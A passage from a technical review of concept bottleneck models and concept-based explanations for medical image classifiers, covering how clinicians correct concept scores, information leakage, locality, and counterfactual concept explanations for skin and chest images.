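Looking at other knees with the same ten concept values can help her choose between these explanations. If radiologists gave nearly all of them grade 2, the label predictor has probably learned a bad rule. If the grades vary, no label predictor could get them all right, because it receives the same inputs for each knee. In that case, the radiologists may have used a finding outside the list or graded inconsistently.

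Both are plausible for this dataset. The description of the highest grade includes definite deformity, but one of the findings Koh and colleagues dropped was attrition, the wearing away of the bone surface. *ClinNet* (2026), which presents another grading model, cites repeated findings that radiologists disagree with each other and with their own earlier grades, especially in early disease. Two radiologists graded each X-ray in the dataset. A third resolved their disagreement only if they differed on whether the original grade was at least 2, or on how the knee had changed between visits. Otherwise the more senior reader's grade stood, so a dispute between grades 2 and 3 could remain unresolved.

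### When the test misleads

Getting the right label after correcting a concept does not prove that the label predictor is sound. In the invented melanoma case, swapping the weights of the veil and the streaks gave the right diagnosis even though the model still missed the veil. The wrong diagnosis required both the concept error and a label predictor that was sensitive to it, so correcting either could have fixed the diagnosis.

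Two concept errors can also offset each other. Suppose false bone spurs add 0.4 to a knee's grade and missed narrowing subtracts 0.6, so the output is 0.2 too low. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs, the output becomes 0.6 too low, and she may wrongly conclude that the label predictor caused the error. She should therefore start by replacing all the doubtful scores together.

If the label is still wrong after the concepts are corrected, the concept predictor may still be at fault. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that correcting several concepts can increase a CBM's error, and attributes this to leakage. The label predictor may have relied on extra information in a score, which the correction removes. A reviewer can't see this in the displayed list, so someone has to audit the scores separately, as the next section describes. Koh and colleagues'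 control model is another reason for caution, because its scores matched the concepts poorly.

Some newer models also change the scores of concepts that nobody checked. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that adjusts related concepts after each correction, which saves effort when a person corrects only a few. In simulations, this made the other concepts more accurate on bird photos, but on animal photos the average quality of the concept scores fell slightly at first and recovered only after more corrections. If a diagnosis becomes correct in such a model, the reviewer has to hold the other scores fixed to learn whether the concept she corrected was responsible.

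The "true" value may also be wrong. Koh and colleagues entered a zero for participants whose spurs nobody assessed, so if the model detects a spur in one of them, it counts as an error. An oracle would then delete a spur that might be real. A radiologist who knows the reference grade can make a similar mistake by reading borderline narrowing in whichever way makes the model predict that grade.

### Oracle corrections in cancer imaging

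In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tested oracle corrections on breast masses and calcifications in mammograms and on lung nodules in CT scans. Only 10% of the training patients had concept annotations. For the others, the model learned from how often each concept occurs in benign and malignant cases. At test time, they replaced every concept prediction that fell on the wrong side of its threshold and left the label predictor unchanged.

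The results are areas under the curve (AUC). For the diagnosis, this is the probability that a random malignant case scores higher than a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Task | Concept AUC | Diagnosis AUC before correction | After correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast masses | 0.741 | 0.825 | 0.836 | 0.011 |
| Breast calcifications | 0.787 | 0.767 | 0.801 | 0.034 |
| Lung nodules | 0.642 | 0.764 | 0.903 | 0.139 |

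Wrong concepts seem to explain little of the model's difficulty with breast masses. The AUC was still only 0.836 after all of them were corrected, so most of the remaining errors must have other sources, such as the model's weights or signs of cancer missing from the list of shapes, margins and breast density. The label predictor had also learned from predicted concept scores, so it may not have made full use of the corrected ones.

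The gain for lung nodules is much larger, partly because the concept predictor was worse and left more to correct. But both the concepts and the label came from radiologists' opinions. A nodule counted as malignant if the radiologists' median malignancy score was above 3, and Ma and Gilhuijs left out nodules with a median of exactly 3. They obtained most of the concepts from median scores too. Correcting the concepts therefore gave the model more of the judgement of the same radiologists who determined the label, and the gain might be smaller if measured against biopsy results.

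### Why a clinician would gain less

Ma and Gilhuijs acknowledge that their oracle correction relies on knowing in advance which concepts are wrong. A clinician has to find them and may change some that were right. Suppose a model gets one concept out of ten wrong, and a clinician replaces all ten scores with her own readings, each of which has a 90% chance of being right. She will probably fix the original error but introduce 0.9 new ones on average, so the expected number of wrong concepts is still one, whereas oracle correction would leave none.

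Wrong corrections may also do more damage in models that benefit more from right ones. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that both effects grow when predictions depend more strongly on the concept scores. The quality of the training annotations matters too. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), correcting every concept brought a model trained on clean annotations to 99.8% accuracy. Models trained on noisy annotations reached a lower maximum accuracy, and even slight errors in the corrections reduced it markedly further.

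The knee experiment is more realistic in one respect, because most of the values its oracle supplied came from a single radiologist rather than a consensus. Koh and colleagues think this hints that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but say that only careful studies with people could show it. People made the corrections themselves in the skin, email and bird experiments, described later.

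### Which concepts to check first

A reviewer with little time needs to decide which concepts to correct first. Two simple options are to start with the concepts the model is least certain about or with those that influence the label most. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) report in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* that, for the same number of corrections, an informed order can reduce the error more than tenfold compared with the usual baseline. The size of the benefit depended considerably on the granularity of the corrections.

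The two criteria can rank concepts differently. In *Knee-xRAI* (2026), a system that grades knees from named features, removing the evidence on joint space narrowing reduced the share of grade 4 knees it recognised from 88% to 0%. But its grading of bone spurs agreed only modestly with manual labels, with an average kappa of 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Narrowing strongly influences the grade, but the spur scores may need checking more often. A sensible order of review has to combine how likely a score is to be wrong with how much correcting it would change the label.

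*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* tested a similar approach on misclassified cases, correcting one concept at a time until the label was right. Ranking concepts by how much a correction could gain required fewer corrections than ranking them by general importance. The first ranking targets the correct class, so it suits retrospective review. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a fixed order that favours concepts that are informative about the label and do not repeat each other. On face photos with 40 concepts, three simulated corrections gave nearly perfect accuracy.

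### ReCAP: a short list of concepts

*ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a few predicted concepts that are enough for the diagnosis, so a clinician has less to verify. It queries the concept predictor about one concept at a time, and each result is yes, no or an abstention. To decide when to abstain, it runs the predictor repeatedly with random parts switched off and checks how much the result varies.

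To choose the next concept, ReCAP in effect draws a line between every two possible cases that have different diagnoses. An answer rules out the cases that do not match it and cuts their lines. The method picks the concept that it expects to cut the most, which is the one with the lowest value of

Σ_a p(a)³ · G(a)

Here p(a) is the probability of answer a, given the answers so far. G(a) is the uncertainty that would remain after that answer, measured as the probability that two diagnoses drawn at random from the remaining possibilities would differ.

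In an invented example, half of all lesions are malignant. Concept A is present in half of the lesions, and the probability of malignancy is 90% with it and 10% without it. Its value is 0.045. Concept B is present in only 10% of lesions but always means cancer, and its value is 0.36. Concept C is present in half of the lesions and is unrelated to cancer on its own, yet its value is 0.125. The rule therefore ranks A first, but it ranks C above B.

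This preference helps when C is informative in combination with another concept. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues simulated a diagnosis that depends mainly on whether exactly one of two findings is present. After two questions, ReCAP was right in 79.9% of cases, while the usual rule of picking the most informative concept at each step was right in 69.8%. When the researchers made the pair irrelevant to the diagnosis, ReCAP still began with one of the two and was 23.5 percentage points less accurate than the usual rule.

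Questioning stops when the remaining uncertainty is low enough, or at a preset limit. A final step deletes concepts whose removal leaves the diagnosis the same and barely changes the probabilities.

The method's main guarantee is that, for a fixed number of questions, ReCAP's rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the separation between diagnoses that the best possible strategy could achieve. The guarantee assumes exact probabilities, so errors in the learned ones weaken it, and it does not cover whether the concepts are correct. On the knee data, the rule reached at least 98.9% of the optimum.

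A separate result limits the average number of wrong concepts. If every answer other than an abstention has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, whatever the earlier answers were, a list of three such answers contains at most 0.15 errors on average. But a developer can't establish that condition from an average error rate, because the predictor may fail more often after particular sequences of answers. A model that always abstained would also satisfy the bound.

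The experiments directly measured whether the listed concepts were correct on five medical datasets. With the strongest earlier method, 27.1% of correct diagnoses relied on at least one wrong concept, compared with 9.6% for ReCAP. ReCAP's lists were also shorter, averaging 2.0 concepts instead of 4.7. In these averages, 200 skin images count as much as the X-rays of 4,506 knee patients. On the knee X-rays alone, 90% of ReCAP's lists contained no wrong concept, compared with 70% for the same earlier method. ReCAP's accuracy there was 74.8%, about the same as an ordinary CBM's.

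Part of the improvement comes from showing fewer concepts. On the knee X-rays, the final deletion step shortened the lists from 5.4 concepts to 2.9 and raised the share without errors from 88% to 90%. A deleted concept may still have influenced which questions came next. On blood cell images, ReCAP's lists were also more reliable than other methods' lists of the same length, so shorter lists don't fully explain the improvement there.

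The diagnosis was still wrong for about a quarter of the knees, and a list of concepts without errors is less useful in those cases. In one published example, the earlier method used six concepts, all correct, and still gave a knee the wrong grade. A reviewer would find nothing to correct in that list and would have to check the concepts outside it and the label predictor. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues did not test corrections by people, and they say validation with clinicians is a next step.

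## Does a concept score mean what its name says?

The review of a misgraded knee works only if the bone spur score gives the label predictor information only about bone spurs. Training doesn't guarantee this. A score is usually a number between 0 and 1, but a concept that is either present or absent needs only two values. The model can use the values in between to pass on other information, which is the leakage mentioned in earlier sections.

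### Two scores for the same veil

Suppose an invented model has a single concept, the blue-whitish veil, and receives only lesions that have one. Half of them are melanomas. During joint training, the concept predictor has settled on a score of 0.61 for the moles and 0.64 for the melanomas. Both are above 0.5, so the interface shows "veil present" every time, and concept accuracy is 100%. The label predictor computes

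s = 100(ĉ − 0.625)

so a difference of 0.03 in the veil score decides the diagnosis.

| | Mole | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|
| Veil score | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| s | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Probability after an expert sets the veil to 1 | almost 1 | almost 1 |

Both diagnoses are right at first. If an expert then sets the mole's veil score to 1, the score correctly describes the lesion, but the diagnosis becomes wrong because the correction replaces the 0.61, which was the label predictor's only evidence that the lesion was harmless.

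The contributions still add up exactly, but they no longer describe the veil. With the average score of 0.625 as the baseline, the veil contributes +1.5 in the melanoma, which a dermatologist would find reasonable, but −1.5 in the mole, as if a veil were evidence against cancer. With a baseline of 0, it contributes +64 in the melanoma and +61 in the mole, and a reviewer would hardly notice the difference that matters. A weight of 100 might make her suspicious, but not every label predictor has weights she can inspect.

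Leakage can mislead a reviewer about the cause of a mistake in two ways. Suppose the model gives a melanoma a veil score of 0.61 and calls it benign. Setting the score to 1 corrects the diagnosis, so the reviewer may conclude that the model underestimated the veil and ask for more training images of veils, although the model had found it. If the model instead gives a mole a score of 0.64 and calls it malignant, setting the score to 1 doesn't change the diagnosis. The reviewer will then suspect the label predictor or the biopsy, although the error came from the concept predictor, which had encoded the wrong diagnosis in the veil score.

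One easy check is to make the same correction on cases that have the same true concepts and that the model diagnosed correctly. If the diagnoses of those cases get worse, the original scores probably contained information other than the concepts they were named for. An improvement after a correction doesn't rule out this leakage, because a correction can help even when the scores leak.

### One concept that predicts too well

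In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested the knee model for leakage. They trained versions with only one of the ten concepts and compared each with a label predictor that received the true value of that concept. If a score contains information only about its concept, the model should not do much better than that predictor.

Predicting the grade from the true value of one concept gave a typical error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. With a single concept score from the jointly trained models, the error was 0.44 to 0.50. Using all ten scores gave an error of 0.42, so the other nine improved the prediction only slightly. A joint model's score for a single finding was therefore close to an estimate of the grade. Scores from the independent and sequential models mostly gave errors similar to those from the true values,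 ranging from 0.56 to 0.79.

Margeloiu and colleagues trained their model with the same weight on the concept error as in the original knee experiment. Their test shows that this weight does not prevent leakage, but it does not measure how much the original ten-concept model leaked.

### Measuring the extra information

Concept accuracy cannot detect the code in the veil example, because 0.61 and 0.64 both count as correct. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, instead use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

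CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

where c_i is the true concept, ĉ_i its score, y the label, and H(y) the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the concepts. In the veil example, the true concept is the same for every lesion and gives no information about the diagnosis, while the score settles it. CTL is therefore 1, its maximum.

A second measure, interconcept leakage (ICL), makes the same comparison between pairs of concepts. It is high if the veil score reveals more about the streaks score than real veils reveal about real streaks. If a model has high ICL for this pair, a reviewer who overwrites the veil score also deletes information about the streaks.

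To test the measures, Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracies. In one pair, both models predicted every concept and label correctly. When the true concepts replaced the concept scores, the first model lost no accuracy, while the second fell 67 percentage points short of a label predictor trained on true concepts. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in all three pairs, all of which used synthetic data.

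Across eight datasets or versions of datasets, the correlation between CTL and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. The lowest value came from magnified images of skin lesions, the only medical data in the test. CTL still did better there than an older measure, which had a correlation of about zero.

The experiments also suggest several causes of leakage. It increased when training gave little weight to the concepts, and when the scores could carry more information than the concepts required. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear label predictor for a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9, which is a problem because developers often choose linear predictors to make the model easier to interpret. Giving the concepts more weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

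Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a different quantity, I(y; ĉ | c), which is the information the scores add about the label when the true concepts are already known. They estimate it by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, then comparing how well the two predict the label. On synthetic data, the estimates generally followed the amount of leakage the experimenters had built in. However, they also depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the real quantity.

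The two measures can disagree about the same model. For a single concept,

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(y; ĉ | c) − I(y; c | ĉ)

CTL uses the left side. The first term on the right is the leaked information, and the second is the information about the label that the true concept contains but the score has lost. If a poor concept predictor loses as much information as it leaks, CTL is zero despite the leakage.

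This may help explain a dispute about scores rounded to 0 or 1. Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded scores as free of leakage by construction. Makonnen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that rounded scores also leak, though less. Rounding removes the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, but if a model reports nonexistent bone spurs mostly in badly damaged knees, even a wrong "yes" carries information about the grade.

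### A stricter bottleneck and its price

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* traces leakage to the training objective. A CBM's training rewards each score for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. A score could even encode the whole image and still predict its concept.

The proposed remedy, the Minimal CBM, penalizes scores that move away from a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is +3 if it is present and −3 if it is absent. Training also adds random noise to the scores, which makes it harder to encode extra information in small differences.

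To test this, the researchers left properties that affect the label off the concept list. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these properties the scores removed, beyond what the listed concepts removed.

| Images | Hidden information, ordinary CBM | Hidden information, strictest Minimal CBM | Label accuracy, ordinary CBM | Label accuracy, strictest Minimal CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
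| Simple 3D shapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Small everyday photos | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |

On the 3D shapes, most of the ordinary CBM's accuracy came from properties that were not on its concept list. The penalty's effectiveness varied between datasets, and on the everyday photos it removed little of the hidden information.

A lighter penalty on the 3D shapes left only 2.5% of the hidden information, but accuracy stayed at 100%. A small leak can therefore be enough to solve the whole task, so a reviewer can't assume from a low leakage figure that the predictions come from the concepts.

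### When the concept list is incomplete

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Concept lists are usually incomplete, partly because experts can't foresee every property that will matter, and a model restricted to such a list loses accuracy. A model that is right only 30% of the time is not useful, even if its concept scores are free of leakage.

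Parisini and colleagues describe a clinical case where this becomes dangerous. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, and one of its concepts is tumour grade, or how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its concept scores. When a doctor corrects the tumour grade, the recommendation could then change for a reason unrelated to the grade.

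Developers can check for this problem before they train the full model. Parisini and colleagues advise fitting several label predictors, from simple to complex, to the annotated concepts alone. If even the most complex predictor is inaccurate, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. When they removed some of the 18 concepts from the skin lesion dataset, the accuracy of a label predictor trained on the true concept values fell from 99.9% to 84.0%.

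Espinosa Zarlenga would let the model keep the extra information if corrections leave it intact. Leakage is "benign" when the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and the information about each concept is in the part of the representation that a correction replaces. The veil model fails because it stores the concept and the code in one number. To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective that measures the label error when every concept has its true value.

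The main test used bird photos with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. The leaky model had 500 unnamed numbers that its label predictor could use alongside the 22 concepts. It identified 73.3% of the birds, while an independently trained CBM without the extra numbers identified 47.6%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well. As true values gradually replaced the concept scores, the leaky model was more accurate on average, but it had started far ahead. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the independent CBM.

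The similar weights are less reassuring for someone reviewing a mistake. Five hundred small weights can together have more effect than five large ones, and the gain of 26 percentage points depends on the unnamed numbers, so those numbers must determine many of the predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems only partly right, because although such a model lacks some of the reasons for the true label, its prediction still follows from the listed concepts, and a reviewer can trace it. A mistake that comes from the 500 unnamed numbers may not show up in the list. But the model without those numbers made almost twice as many mistakes, so a hospital could reasonably prefer the more accurate model if its interface also showed how much the unnamed numbers contributed to each case.

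Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments shows that a model that responds well to corrections does not necessarily have accurate concept scores before correction. The experiment used an ordinary network that was not trained to predict concepts, but true concept values replaced the activity of 22 chosen neurons during training. The finished network became more accurate when given true concept values, but before correction the neurons' average AUC for the concepts was only 0.81, compared with 0.94 for the two bird models.

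### When lower harm misleads

Some developers train models specifically so that corrections do less harm. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show that the usual harm figure can improve even when the corrected predictions get worse. They measure the *loss* on each case, which is low when the model gives the right diagnosis a high probability. Harm H is the average increase in loss after a correction, counting helpful corrections as zero. Useful gain G is the average decrease, counting harmful corrections as zero. Therefore

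loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.60 before correction, with H = 0.05 and G = 0.20. Its loss after correction is 0.60 + 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.45. A model that starts at the same loss and ignores every correction has zero harm, but its loss stays at 0.60. Harm can also fall because a model's first predictions are worse, which leaves less room for corrections to increase the loss.

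The clinical test used breast ultrasound images from three sources. The concepts were six groups of descriptors from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary for breast imaging. These groups included the lesion's margin and orientation. Lai and colleagues compared a training method that minimises the average loss over the possible corrections of an image with one that minimises the worst loss. They gave both models the same starting predictions and then replaced different combinations of concepts with the experts' annotations.

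Training for the worst case reduced harm in all 21 comparisons, but it reduced useful gain more. For models trained only on images from one hospital, the loss after correction was 0.009 higher on that hospital's images and 0.140 higher on one of the public collections. A developer who chose the method with less harm would have picked the less helpful one on all three sources.

The comparison uses a shared starting point to measure only the response to corrections, so it doesn't establish which complete model is better. Before correction, the models trained for the worst case were slightly better at separating benign from malignant lesions. The corrections were simulated using stored annotations.

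Experiments on birds show the two misleading effects separately. A penalty on harmful corrections lowered harm for all 80 concept lists but increased the loss for all 80, and almost all of that increase was present before any correction. In a second experiment, Lai and colleagues fixed the starting predictions. They could then match the penalised model's average harm, gain and loss almost exactly by rescaling how strongly an unpenalised model responded to single corrections.

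If no correction changes the model's output much, correcting a serious concept error will also have little effect, and a reviewer examining a single mistake may wrongly rule that error out as the cause. She should know how much corrections usually change this model's output before she interprets a small change.

### Whether the score comes from the right part of the image

A concept score can be free of leaked label information and still come from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) treats locality, meaning which pixels produced the score, as a separate problem from leakage.

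Margeloiu and colleagues raised this question in 2021. Their heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This also happened in independently trained models, where the label doesn't influence the concept predictor. However, they suspected that heatmaps might not be suitable for checking this.

Raman and colleagues tested this more directly by covering parts of the image. In bird photos, covering the body part that a concept refers to changed the concept's score by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In everyday photos, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095 respectively. In one example, the model still predicted the tail colour when the tail was covered, presumably from the head and body.

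The problem may be smaller in medicine than the bird result suggests. In this version of the bird dataset, all training images of a species have the same attributes, so a concept predictor can recognise the species and infer the tail colour. Radiologists, by contrast, annotated each knee X-ray individually, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings.

Correlated findings could still cause the same problem in a clinic. Raman and colleagues prove that if a concept is correlated strongly enough with others, a predictor can be accurate without using any evidence of that concept. A model might infer hardened bone from a narrowed joint space and be right for most patients, but it would be wrong about the unusual knee that has only one of the two. In the experiments, training on more varied combinations of concepts made the scores more consistent when other concepts changed.

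The result also depends on how the experimenter disturbs the image. In synthetic pictures with unrelated shapes in different positions, a seven-layer model predicted every concept correctly. Covering a shape changed its own concept's score by 0.50, while covering another shape changed that score by 0.05. But when an algorithm searched for the most damaging change outside the relevant region, it could move the score from one extreme to the other. Covering is closer to what a radiologist might want to check, such as whether the bone spur score falls when the spur is hidden.

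### Agreement with the expert and faithfulness to the model

*ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) combines several such checks in one audit, applied to photographs of the retina. The audit disturbs regions of a photograph and records how the responses change for concepts such as lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. It then fits a second model, called a surrogate, to predict these changes from which regions were disturbed, giving more weight to disturbed versions that are closer to the original photograph. The surrogate estimates which regions affected the response for each concept.

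Mollapour and colleagues compared concepts from MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, with concepts from a vision-language model. MedSAM was better at linking concepts to the right regions. The vision-language model's explanations were more faithful for blood vessels and more stable under some image artefacts. The better source therefore depended on the concept and the kind of reliability measured.

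MedSAM's surrogate reached an R² of 0.85, meaning that it reproduced about 85% of the variation in the concept responses. This measures how well the surrogate imitates those responses, so a model that detected vessels from the wrong region in a predictable way could get the same R². The audit also covers only the step from image to concept, so it does not test whether a diagnosis depended on the concept.

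An explanation can pass a test of *agreement with an expert's reasoning* and fail a test of *faithfulness*, or the reverse. The first test checks whether the explanation points to the region a specialist would choose, and the second checks whether it describes what the model computed.

Suppose a model reports lung cancer on a chest X-ray, and the explanation names a mass in the right lung. Radiologists who see the mass would probably rate the explanation highly. To test its faithfulness, a researcher could remove the mass from the image and see whether the predicted probability of cancer falls. If the model had instead responded to a hospital's marker in the corner, the probability would hardly change. An explanation that named the marker would be faithful, but the radiologists would probably rate it poorly.

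Choosing explanation methods by radiologists' ratings alone can therefore favour methods that hide a model's bad reasons. When radiologists review a mistake, the explanation's faithfulness to the model has to take priority over their ratings. If a faithful explanation shows that the model relied on the marker, the radiologist's disagreement with that reason helps locate the fault in the model.

In a CBM, the contributions can show exactly how the label predictor used the scores, but any leakage in the scores also affects the contributions. The veil's +1.5 in the invented melanoma was arithmetically correct, and a dermatologist would have agreed with it. She would have had to compare it with the veil's contribution in the mole, or correct the score in both lesions, to find out that it did not measure the veil's effect.

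## Skin and chest images: explaining one mistake of an ordinary classifier

The corrections described so far need a model with concept scores. Many medical image classifiers are ordinary networks without such scores, so a reviewer who finds a misread X-ray has no score to change. *Conceptual counterfactual explanations*, or CCE, can be used instead. The method searches for concepts that would have to be stronger or weaker in the network's internal representation of an image for the network to label it correctly. Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou introduced it in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*. Their experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used networks that are small by present standards.

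### How the search works

The user first builds a bank of concept vectors, as in TCAV. For their general bank, Abid and colleagues started with 170 concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blur. For each concept, they collected 100 images with it and 100 without it, and fitted a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. They kept the 168 concepts whose classifiers were at least 70% accurate on new images. The method leaves the network unchanged and doesn't need its training data.

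The next step splits the network in two. The lower part b turns an image x into a list of internal numbers, and the upper part t turns those numbers into class probabilities. The classifier for concept i has a direction c_i and a constant φ_i, and it gives the image a *margin*:

d_i = c_i · b(x) + φ_i

A positive margin suggests that the concept is present. One unit of a concept equals the largest margin among the images used to learn it, which puts all concepts on the same scale. The scaled vector is therefore v_i = d_i^max · c_i.

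CCE then takes one misclassified image and its correct label y, and looks for the coefficients w that minimise

L(y, t(b(x) + Σ_i w_i v_i)) + α Σ_i |w_i| + β‖w‖

L is the loss for the correct label. The α term pushes most coefficients to zero, so the explanation includes only a few concepts, and the β term discourages large coefficients. Abid and colleagues usually set α to 0.1 and β to 0.01.

Each coefficient also has limits. The search may not add a concept that is already present or remove one that is already absent, and it may not push a concept beyond the range in its example images. Suppose a photo has a margin of −1 for "zoom", and the largest margin in the examples is 2. The coefficient for zoom must then lie between 0 and (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If the photo's margin for "blur" is 1, and the examples range from −3 to 2, the coefficient for blur must lie between (−3 − 1)/2 = −2 and 0. (The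 published formula for the lower limit divides by the smallest margin instead of the largest. That would give +1.33 here and force the search to add blur, so it is probably a misprint.)

A negative coefficient means that the image has too much of a concept for the network to classify it correctly, and a positive one means that it has too little. Coefficients of −0.8 for blur and +0.3 for zoom would mean that the photo is too blurred and, to a lesser extent, taken from too far away. The formula favors changes that raise the probability of the correct label but doesn't require that label to become the most probable, so a reviewer should check that the network predicts it after the changes.

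### Tests with planted causes

To test the method on models with a known flaw, Abid and colleagues trained 20 classifiers on photos of five animals. In each classifier's training photos, one animal appeared only in a particular context, such as dogs only in snow. They then collected 50 misclassified photos per classifier in which that animal appeared without that context, and ran CCE on each photo separately. They counted how often the planted concept was among CCE's top three.

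| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Median rank, averaged over the 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 2% | 82.7 |
| Derivative along each concept vector | 0.3% | 76.5 |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% | 4.6 |
| CCE on a control model with no planted flaw | 4% | 32.3 |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% | 2.0 |
| CCE | 95% | 1.85 |

The comparison with CoCoX is uncertain because its code was not available, so Abid and colleagues had to write their own version. The simpler form of CCE adds one unit of each concept separately and ranks concepts by how much the probability of the right label rises. It did better than the full method for seven of the 20 classifiers. Most of the full method's lead comes from the classifier whose training images showed dogs only with chairs, where the full method scored 98% and the simpler form 36%.

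Abid and colleagues chose the top three because shorter lists gave lower and noisier scores. For the snow classifier, "muzzle" or "dog" sometimes took the first two places. Across the 20 classifiers, the lower quartile of the planted concept's rank averaged 1.80, and the concept was in the top three for at least 70% of each classifier's mistakes. These summary figures imply that for at least eight classifiers, the planted concept ranked first in no more than about a quarter of the mistakes, so a reviewer who read only the top concept would often have missed the planted flaw.

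The 95% seems to measure how often CCE detects an association that the model has learned, whether or not that association caused the particular mistake. The classifier that saw elephants only with buildings misclassified 28% of elephants without a building, but also 18% of elephants with one. If those rates are typical, the missing building explains only about a third of the mistakes, yet CCE put "building" in the top three for every mistake it examined. The bird classifier with sand shows the same pattern, with error rates of 34% without sand and 22% with it, and a CCE score of 96%. Each error rate comes from only 50 photos, so the share of mistakes explained by the missing concept is imprecise.

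Results from the control models, which had no planted flaw, support this reading. CCE still put "water" in the top three for 66% of the misclassified birds, and "horse" for 50% of the dogs in another comparison. The control classifier may have learned from ordinary photos that birds often appear near water.

Another test examines the cause of a single mistake more directly, because the experimenters produced the mistake themselves. They gradually removed the colour from 25 photos of green Granny Smith apples. As the probability of the right label fell, the average coefficient for "greenness" rose, although a few photos didn't follow the trend.

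### What the clinicians confirmed

The first medical application used Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 skin photos from online atlases. Abid and colleagues trained a network to choose among 114 skin conditions. It classified 20% of the test photos correctly, far better than guessing. They added eight concepts to the general bank: dark skin, skin hair, zoom, brightness, contrast and three kinds of blur.

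For allergic contact dermatitis, a rash caused by contact with an allergen, the training data contained 259 photos of the lightest skin tones and 24 of the darkest. The network misclassified 24 photos of this condition on dark skin, and in 23 of them "dark skin" was among the three concepts with the most negative coefficients. This suggests that the network needed more photos of the rash on dark skin. However, a random split that put 80% of the photos in training should have left only about six such photos for testing, which is hard to reconcile with the 24 misclassified. Abid and colleagues also don't report how often "dark skin" appeared for conditions with enough dark-skin photos, so it is difficult to judge how specific the finding is.

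In three other photos, CCE pointed to blur, too little zoom and too much hair. The explanations sometimes also included irrelevant concepts from the general bank, such as "water" or "ashcan". Abid and colleagues attribute these to similar textures and expect users to discard them.

The second application concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air in the chest cavity. A network was trained to detect it on frontal X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. Its AUC fell from 0.903 to 0.779 on X-rays from Stanford. The Stanford collection also includes X-rays taken from the side, which were absent from the network's training data. Abid and colleagues selected 150 misclassified side views, and the concept "lateral view" received the most negative coefficient in all 150.

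That result is weaker than it looks. Every image was a side view, and there were only six clinical concepts: two viewing directions, two other conditions, gender and age under 24. The experiment didn't include side views that the network had classified correctly. If "lateral view" also had the strongest effect for those images, it would describe the image rather than the reason for the mistake.

The paper's abstract describes the insights as confirmed by clinicians. A dermatologist judged that the skin explanations were plausible reasons why those photos might be hard to classify. The chest result matched a cardiologist's expectation that a network may fail on a view it was not trained on. These judgements are useful for assessing whether the explanations make medical sense, but they are closer to agreement with an expert than to faithfulness. The clinicians did not compare the explanations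 with rival ones, and nobody took a sharper or closer photo to test whether the network would classify it correctly. Abid and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### SkinCon: a vocabulary for skin disease

Most of the eight added skin concepts describe the photo rather than the disease. A dermatologist would also want to know whether the network had missed an ulcer or misjudged a raised patch. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) provides images labelled with such clinical concepts. Two dermatologists chose 48 standard clinical terms for the shape, texture and colour of a lesion. One dermatologist then marked which terms applied to each of 3,230 images from Fitzpatrick17k and 656 from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), a collection with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and a wider range of skin tones.

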